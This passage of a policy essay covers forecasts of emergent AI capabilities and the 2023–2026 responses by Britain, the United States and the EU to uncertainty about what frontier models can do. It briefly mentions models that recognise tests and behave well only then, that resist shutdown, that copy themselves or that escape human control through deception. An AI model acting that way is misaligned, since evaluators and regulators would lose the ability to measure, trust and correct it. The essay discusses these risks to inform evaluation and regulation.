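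In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. In their paper, he and his colleagues were more careful, writing that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages but that models may still have others that are truly emergent. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but they thought this was an incomplete explanation because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to pick a category. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving while the scores were still close to random, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

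Later experiments support a middle position. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used continuous measures such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and still found that performance rose sharply only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some apparent jumps to chance. When researchers trained many small models on addition, changing only the random seed, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. A company that can afford only one training run at the largest size therefore sees only one of the possible results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported cases but not all, since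 researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

All-or-nothing scoring may also be right for a government worried about attacks. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to reach a hospital's patient records has not reached them. The hospital would notice a change in the number of successful attacks, but not a gradual improvement in a model's skill at each step. If the model's reliability at each of the ten steps rises gradually from 80% to 99%, its rate of successful attacks jumps from 11% to 90%.

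Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful here, because testers who score each step separately can anticipate the jump. How precisely they can predict it depends on the number of steps in the attack. Suppose they forecast a reliability of 0.95 per step and may be wrong by 0.02 either way. A ten-step attack would then succeed between 48% and 74% of the time. A fifty-step attack would succeed between 3% and 22% of the time, so the highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest.

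### Predicting scores on particular tests

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines an obstacle to forecasting that is specific to multiple-choice exams, using five families of models. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 will get the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, and wrong if one of them has 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. On one science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% once the researchers compared that answer with the alternatives, and fell further when they converted the probabilities into marks. Continuous scoring did not solve this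 problem, although the 2023 paper might have led people to hope it would.

The problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that a simple trend linking loss to task performance fitted well in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

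Some forecasters predict results on hard tests from results on easy ones, without using the loss. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared 77 public models from 21 families and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in their scores on standard tests. The first factor, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone. Using only the weaker models, Ruan and colleagues predicted the stronger ones' results on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. They also used models weaker than GPT-4 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks. They published their formulas in advance, and four months later the predictions held up on newly released models.

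This is strong evidence that many "sudden" abilities improve smoothly but were measured at too few points. But the method requires a model's scores on the easy tests, so forecasters need to either have the model already or forecast those scores too. They can forecast the scores within a family of similarly trained models, because the main factor rises steadily with computing power. In a new family, ability may rise with computing power at a different rate.

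Work from 2026 has improved on these results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its scores so far in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard kind of curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what score a developer can expect to reach, with high probability, from a given amount of computing power once post-training is done. This is more useful to a safety tester than the average score, because the danger comes from the best version that somebody manages to build.

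If every small model scores zero on a hard test, there is no trend from which to forecast how larger models will score. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) create a trend by giving the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, models in one family scored close to zero without help until training reached 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that computing power scored above 7%. Scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and model size, so the researchers can fit a single formula to both, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided scores.

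A version of this method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while the usual method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three sets of problems, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

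Hinted forecasts largely rebut the 2022 claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities from smaller models, but they have limits that matter for safety. The large model in the mathematics forecast used only about a third as much computing power as GPT-3 did in 2020. Van Adrichem and colleagues leave long agent tasks, the kind most relevant to cyberattacks, to future work. The simplest hints also require testers to have a correct solution to reveal, so they suit school mathematics much better than the design of a new weapon, for which testers may have no solution and would not want to write one.

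### Gains after training

Even a perfect forecast of a trained model's ability would soon go out of date, because people keep finding ways to improve the model's performance after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such methods and compared them by their "compute-equivalent gain". If a new tool improves a model's performance as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the gain is 5.

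"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", a 2023 paper, estimates how much more computing power would be needed in training to match the improvement from methods applied afterwards. Most of the methods it could measure matched a more than 5-fold increase in training computing power, and several matched more than a 20-fold increase. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine matched more than a 20-fold increase on some tests. Asking a model to reason step by step matched more than a 9-fold increase on many tests, and having a second program pick the best of 100 attempted solutions matched more than a 26-fold increase on a mathematics test. Any additional training typically took less than 1% of the original computing power, although some methods made the model up to 200 times more expensive to run.

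Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the gains are also narrow. For example, giving a model a calculator doesn't improve its history essays. But because the improvements cost so little, far more people can afford to make them than the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model, and they can do so after the government has finished testing. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one.

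Developers have since built some of these methods into their products. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* covers "reasoning models". Developers train these models to work through problems in many steps, and the models can search for solutions while answering. Testers no longer have to discover that step-by-step reasoning helps, but they have to decide how much computing power to let the model use on each question.

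The same gap appears in forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used past trends to predict how AI agents would perform at the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They expected a success rate of 54% for general agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents available. They said both figures might be too low because their method ignored recent progress in using more computing power when answering. A capability threshold of 70% would fall between the two forecasts, so whether a model crossed it would depend on how much effort went into elicitation.

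### From a predicted score to a predicted harm

Developers can now often predict a new model's score on a task reasonably well if the task has a known solution and they have a series of similar smaller models. The first premise of the case for early testing, that nobody can state the next model's capabilities in advance, is therefore too strong. Such forecasts could save testers a good deal of work. If the threshold on a test is 50%, the test can probably wait when the forecast is 10%, but it is worth running when the forecast is 45%, because forecasts are typically off by four or five points.

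Much of the remaining uncertainty exists only for the government, because only the developer has the small models and knows what data went into them. The data matter because, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss reliably predicts ability only as long as the training data stay the same. OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4's training had behaved very predictably across different scales, but this was little help to officials who could not see the smaller runs. Requiring companies to hand over their forecasts could remove some of the government's uncertainty before the model exists, and more cheaply than testing.

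Forecasts are much less helpful with abilities that nobody has thought to look for, because every forecasting method from 2024 to 2026 starts with a particular test. Ganguli and colleagues' point about open-ended requests applies to current models as much as to GPT-3. Red-teaming is just as open-ended, so it handles this problem better than a forecast or a fixed set of questions, although it can't cover everything.

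A model's score is also weak evidence of how much harm it would do. A forecaster might correctly predict that a model will solve 80% of the problems in a hacking competition without knowing whether it could get past active defenders, whether criminals would choose it over their existing tools, or whether its safeguards would stop them. An ordinary capability test has the same weakness, because it also produces only a score. Doubt about real-world harm is therefore a good reason to fund uplift studies and trials on realistic, defended networks, but a weaker reason for governments to run another question set, since the developer can increasingly predict the result.

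## 2023: Britain and the United States make uncertainty a reason to test

Two papers from 2023 used the research on unpredictable AI abilities as a basis for advice to governments. Seven people worked on both papers, and each had authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that would have to follow the advice. By early November, Britain had a government institute for testing AI, and President Biden had ordered a reporting scheme for the largest American models.

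### Looking for abilities nobody intended

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) starts from Ganguli and colleagues' finding that general-purpose models develop abilities nobody forecast. A company could therefore unintentionally train a model that is good at deception, hacking or designing weapons, and it can't guard against an ability it doesn't know about. Researchers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and much else, but they had very few tests for extreme harm. The paper's examples of such harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

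Shevlane and colleagues want two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do extreme harm, and cover nine abilities, including hacking, manipulating people, planning over long periods and building other AI systems. Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways its developer didn't intend, or resists being shut down. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it pursued harmful aims of its own. Testers then don't have to estimate how likely misuse is, but somebody still has to before deciding how much to spend on prevention.

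Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers test smaller models for early warnings before training a large one. Developers would then test the large model at intervals during training and pause if the results were worrying enough. Before release, outside researchers and independent auditors would also get access, perhaps for a minimum period fixed by law. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that even use inside the company could require testing first. They advise governments to track dangerous abilities, fund outside testing, require audits of highly capable models, and write the tests into regulation.

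Shevlane and colleagues conclude that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and they list many weaknesses. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered how much better it did when asked to reason step by step, so an early tester would have underestimated it. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might also train models to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. And if an ability appears only in the largest models, testing small ones gives no warning of it. That makes testing the finished model more important, but it weakens the plan to stop dangerous training runs before they begin.

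### The "unexpected capabilities problem"

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term "unexpected capabilities problem" to describe how dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. No released model yet seemed to them to have abilities dangerous enough to cause concern. But because nobody could say which model would be the first, they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might have them.

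They added that users keep finding ways around a released model's safeguards, and that models spread through publication, theft and imitation. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites. Without these two problems, unpredictability would matter much less, because a developer who found an unexpected ability could block its use or withdraw the model. The argument for acting early therefore depends as much on irreversibility as on unpredictability, as it did in the economics of the 1970s.

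Anderljung and colleagues also answered the claim by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that all-or-nothing scoring explains the sudden jumps. They argued that an all-or-nothing result is often what matters, and that a forecaster who wants a smoother measure has to choose one. A wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made only one mistake in its working, and these two measures can give different forecasts. This was a good objection in 2023, but later forecasting methods have weakened it for abilities that already have a test.

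Their proposed regulation has three parts: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification, through a regulator with the power to fine, to a licence to release or even train a model. Governments could start on the standards and the access to information at once. They thought licences would be excessive for the models of 2023. Uncertainty alone would not justify requiring one; evidence would have to point to large-scale harm, and milder methods would have to look inadequate.

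They also sketched how test results should affect a release:

| What the assessment finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely, even after later improvements to the model | Releases it with no special restrictions |
| No severe risk, but much uncertainty | Limits who can get the weights and monitors the model closely, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk from some uses | Releases it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
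| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably contain | Keeps it back, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

In the second row, uncertainty alone leads to a restriction, even though testers have found nothing. The restriction is mild and temporary, and the developer can lift it if the year passes without bad news. This is a more exact account of what uncertainty justifies than governments gave later that year.

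Both papers face the difficulty that testing before release may miss some of a model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to give a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If he is right, a few dozen experts working for a few weeks will miss some abilities. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat a lighter assessment every three months or so after release, and to remain able to withdraw a model quickly. Unpredictable abilities are at least as much a reason to test a model throughout its life and keep its release reversible as to test it beforehand.

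### What British officials said they could not predict

In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK government officials set out the evidence in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that was explicitly not government policy. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the evaluation paper with Shevlane, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

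The officials reproduced Wei and colleagues' graph of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and noted that other researchers disputed it. They wrote that, whoever was right, nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a model would gain from more computing power and data. This claim is compatible with good forecasts of average performance, and it would hold even if every sudden jump resulted from how the abilities were scored.

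Elsewhere in the paper, the officials gave evidence against relying on tests. They reported that users often found abilities that pre-release testing had missed, and that safety testing had no established standards. They also said it was unclear whether models gave people any more help with biological weapons than web search alone, because studies had not yet compared the two.

They concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". That is a reasonable argument for funding some inexpensive research, but it would be a poor one for anything expensive, because the value of a precaution depends heavily on how likely the danger is. In the earlier worked example, the test was worth nothing when the chance of danger was one in a thousand.

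### Sunak's two conclusions

On 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at the Royal Society in London that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that even they didn't always understand what their models "could become capable of" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). They were also competing to build the best models fastest, so he argued that the country shouldn't let them judge the safety of their own models. He said only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine new types of AI to find out what each model could do.

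In the same passage Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, partly because of a general presumption in favour of innovation and partly because nobody could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". He thus used uncertainty about what these models can do as a reason both to test them and not to legislate.

The two conclusions are compatible. Testing costs little and a government can stop it at any time, but a badly drafted law may burden companies for years before Parliament finds time to repeal it. Sunak treated legislation like the dam in the valley, which is hard to reverse, and testing like the research that would show whether to build it.

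However, companies were also making choices that were hard to reverse. While the government studied the matter, they kept releasing models, and some published the weights. Waiting left Parliament free to act later, but nobody could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

Sunak's argument also rules out fewer laws than he suggested. Parliament would need to know a good deal about what models can do before it could write detailed safety standards, but it could require developers to hand over new models for testing knowing only that it lacked this information. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar distinction in July, putting access to information first and licences later if the evidence called for them. A compulsory-testing law would still have been awkward to draft because it would have to define which models it covered, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that none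 of their own definitions was satisfactory.

Sunak's best defence was the practical claim that the leading companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models, which no other country had. If so, a law would have added little at first, and threatening the companies might have made them less cooperative. But a government that tests by invitation can lose its access at any time, most likely when a company expects an embarrassing result.

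Sunak's case for delaying legislation was coherent as a temporary measure, but it gave no way to tell when the delay should end. If every new generation of models is unpredictable, ministers will never fully understand the latest one, and his reason for not legislating will always apply. He could have avoided this with an if-then commitment, by naming a finding that would lead the government to legislate.

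### The Bletchley Declaration

At the summit a week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They attributed the risks of misuse and loss of control partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

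The "therefore" is doubtful, because researchers could predict a model's training loss very accurately without understanding how the model worked. A perfectly predictable ability can also be dangerous. But many governments had to agree on the text, which makes it notable that they acknowledged ignorance about the models as part of the problem.

The signatories agreed on much less about what to do. They said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing. The governments themselves planned to develop safety-testing tools and public-sector expertise, but accepted that countries might take different approaches. None committed to testing any model, and they set no capability threshold, so a country could endorse the declaration's statements about unpredictable and catastrophic risks without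 taking any action.

### An institute to "minimise surprise"

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and given £100 million, into the permanent AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from sudden, unforeseen advances in AI.

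This is an unusual aim for a safety body. A factory inspectorate exists to reduce injuries, and people can judge it by counting them. UK AISI could fully achieve its stated mission by identifying a dangerous ability and informing ministers, even if the company then released the model. The mission follows closely from the argument about uncertainty, which is a reason to find things out but doesn't settle what anyone should do with the findings.

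The department refused to certify models or take responsibility for their release, and it described the institute's evaluations as neither pass-or-fail tests nor conditions for release.

Britain was sensible to decline to certify models, because tests are poor at showing that an ability is absent. But it also chose to do without the power to object to a model, and the limits of testing don't explain that choice. A government could act on a dangerous ability that testers had found without certifying the models in which they found nothing. Britain's reason must have been its wish not to burden developers.

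The department therefore had to rely on persuasion. It expected companies to respond to the institute's results and to act where governments identified risks, and it was working out how this would happen. In the worked example, a test has no value if nobody can act on the result, and here the one able to act was the company whose product was at stake.

### The American commitments of July 2023

The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). In the agreement, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, such as biological and cyber attacks (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported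 that testers would also look for bias and for any tendency of a model to copy itself.

Most of the companies already tested their own models, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the agreement was new in committing all of them to testing by outside experts before release. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, described the agreement as an interim step and explained the hurry by saying that the technology was moving "farther and faster than anything we've seen before".

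Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised to test models that did not yet exist and made no new promise about those that millions of people were using, which makes this an unusually clear case of the argument from uncertainty. The limit suited the companies, but it also had a rationale. The public had been trying out GPT-4 for four months, so further tests were less likely to reveal anything surprising.

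The phrase "more powerful overall" raised another problem. A developer can't be sure a model is more powerful than its rivals until someone tests it. The wording would also exempt a model that is weaker overall, even though it may be better at one dangerous task. There was no obvious way to settle such cases. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that the companies had not said who would audit the technology or hold them to their commitments.

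### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). In its opening sections he gave speed as the main reason for acting, writing that the rapid advance of AI capabilities compelled the United States to lead. He also referred to AI's "opacity and complexity". The order made it American policy to develop standard, repeatable evaluations of AI systems and ways to find and reduce their risks "before they are put to use".

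The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still counted if it had safeguards against these uses, so the definition covered what a determined user could get a model to do, which is also what good elicitation tries to measure.

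Nobody can apply such a definition to a model that is still in training, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a substitute. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests. Until the department settled on better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

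Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the figure of 10²⁶ in July. They thought it might be more than any developer had used so far, and estimated that the computing alone would cost nearly $100 million or more. A regulator can apply such a threshold before training begins, without burdening universities or small companies. The threshold will also cover some harmless models. That would be a serious problem if it triggered a ban, but it matters little when developers only have to file a report, which costs a company of this size almost nothing.

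The larger weakness is that a fixed threshold misses more capable models as methods improve. British officials reported in their discussion paper that better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the developer would not have to report the new model. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. Biden left it to the Commerce Department to update the criteria.

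The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden had few alternatives. Opponents objected that the act was meant to keep the country supplied in emergencies and that he was stretching it to regulate a commercial technology. Their objection would have been stronger if the order had required companies to get a licence, but it gave officials no power to test a model without the company's consent or to stop a release. Asking a few large companies what they were building, and whether it could help make weapons, is fairly close to what the act was for. Relying on an executive order was riskier politically, because another president could cancel it without Congress, as happened on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe,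 Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

### Objections at the time

The largest companies might benefit from rules their own staff had helped to design. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this risk themselves, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to share its views. They proposed clear exemptions for smaller models and financial help for smaller developers. Exemptions protect a university laboratory well enough, but they do little for a new company just large enough to challenge the leaders. Hiring technical staff into government, as Britain did, was a better answer to regulators' dependence on industry expertise.

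In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the British government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm that AI was already causing. In *Government*, an Institute for Government article, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that preparing Britain itself for AI deserved much more attention alongside the summit's international agenda.

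Supporters of testing replied that governments could address both existing harms and future risks. Anderljung and colleagues called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems and described frontier regulation as an addition to that work. The British discussion paper had sections on bias, jobs and misinformation, and UK AISI's first priorities included effects on society. The British government also judged that digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child abuse images were the most likely to materialise by 2025 and would have the greatest impact, according to a summary reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023).

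These replies largely answer the complaint about attention, since it would be hard to show that the money for UK AISI would otherwise have gone to people whom an algorithm had treated unfairly. But the complaint about law remains. Researchers had already documented bias in hiring and lending systems, so another evaluation would have added little. The people affected needed rules that somebody would enforce. Sunak justified delay by saying that nobody can legislate for what they don't understand. That reason doesn't apply to well-understood harms, yet his government was reluctant to regulate AI in general.

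The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up some of these criticisms in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. Its members thought the government had focused too much on a narrow idea of AI safety and might miss the technology's economic benefits. They considered a catastrophe unlikely within three years but couldn't rule one out. Like Sunak, they thought the technology too uncertain for extensive legislation on language models. But they did not think the uncertainty justified having no rules, and they asked the government to develop mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models instead of relying on the promises of a few companies.

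## 2024 to 2026: laws written for models that did not yet exist

If testing is compulsory, as the Lords committee wanted, companies have to know in advance whether the law applies to them. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York therefore needed a trigger, meaning a measurable fact about a model or its developer that makes the law apply, and it had to work for models nobody had built yet. They considered computing power, capability and company size, and usually combined them.

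### Computing power, capability and company size

Before a model exists, its developer knows how much computing power it will take to train. European lawmakers noted in *Recital 112* (available on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) that training requires long planning and a large reservation of chips, so a developer can tell before training ends that its model will cross a computing threshold.

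But computing power is only an indirect measure of ability. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of the American one of 10²⁶. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the best closed models of the time. Training thresholds also do not count the computing power a model uses while answering, which gives reasoning models part of their ability.

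Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but a company can measure that only once there is a model to test, and the result depends on the testers. If a law applies only to models with certain capabilities, a developer that is poor at drawing out those capabilities in tests may honestly conclude that the law doesn't apply. A computing threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on test results. A capability trigger also covers only the abilities it lists. For example, the US order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger it.

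Company size is easy to check from the accounts, and a rule based on it exempts universities and small firms. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a young company can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has sold much.

A law that joins its triggers with "and", for example by covering only large models from rich companies, misses every model that either trigger alone would miss. A law that joins them with "or" covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

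| Measure | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
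| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Seoul commitments | Risk thresholds that each company sets for itself | Voluntary |

### Europe's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that this threshold changes as the most advanced models improve.

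This definition meant lawmakers did not have to list dangerous abilities they could not foresee. It is a reasonable bet, since new abilities will usually appear first in the strongest models. One odd result is that the leading models would count as systemic risks even if all were harmless. Another is that a model may drop out of the definition because rivals have overtaken it, even though it has not become any safer.

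The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, so it uses computing power as one of the relevant approximations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It may then argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must base that argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

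Doubt therefore counts against the developer. This resembles the strong version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacked, except that a developer who fails to remove the doubt may still release the model, but must test it and reduce its risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, so the Act could cover a future model like DeepSeek's.

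*Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. As of July 2026, it was still 10²⁵. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise it. The threshold may need to fall as better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, but it may also need to rise as cheaper hardware pushes more and more ordinary models over it.

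Because the European threshold is lower, it should still cover models as capable as those Biden had in mind until roughly the start of 2027, assuming algorithmic progress continues at the rate British officials estimated in 2023.

Once a model is in the class, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires its developer to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does the testing, and no official has to approve the model before release.

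### The Code of Practice

"State of the art" is vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. The group included Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had described the "unexpected capabilities problem".

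In one of the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". They accept that they should therefore consider the "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories of models" when identifying systemic risks.

The recital applies the precautionary principle more modestly than the Rio Declaration, which was about not postponing protective measures. It uses the principle only to decide which risks a company must analyse, and a forecast too uncertain to justify a ban may be good enough for that. Because forecasts miss abilities that nobody is measuring, the code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

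Companies must also divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that none of their models has reached. They then estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain their assumptions. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, receives the unredacted document. That gives a regulator the developer's own forecasts, which British officials lacked in 2023.

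The tiers work as an if-then commitment. A company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again. The judgement must include a safety margin, much like the buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed, to allow for poor elicitation, later improvements to the model and users getting around safeguards.

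The weak point is that the company defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable. It must justify both to the AI Office, but a firm under commercial pressure will find it easier to write a justification than to cancel a product.

Two of the code's exemptions depend on how much risk a model adds to what already exists. A developer need not protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model, since thieves would gain nothing. A developer can also skip some outside testing if the new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Models released before the code's publication can serve as references if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks unacceptable. The White House commitments of 2023 were also less strict about models already in use, which the public had had time to probe. The comparison between the new model and the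 reference is less reassuring, because it relies partly on lightweight benchmarks, and testers using them may miss capabilities that a determined user could draw out.

### What Brussels can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice".

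The EU's power to test models is stronger than any that Britain or the United States had written into law by 2024. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the developer has provided too little information, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, allows this access to extend to the weights and to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs so that the developer can't see which tests officials run.

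The regulation also allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary grounds for thinking that the company has broken the Act. Since failing to evaluate a model properly is a breach, the Commission could in principle block a release over inadequate testing, even while it remained uncertain whether the model had a dangerous ability.

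So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents involving their models, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter calling for evaluations, fines and market removals if the answers are unsatisfactory. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. Computing power is a less objective trigger for those duties than it appears, because only the developer can measure it.

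According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion suits a law about products, but it leaves a gap in coverage while only the developer's own staff are using a model.

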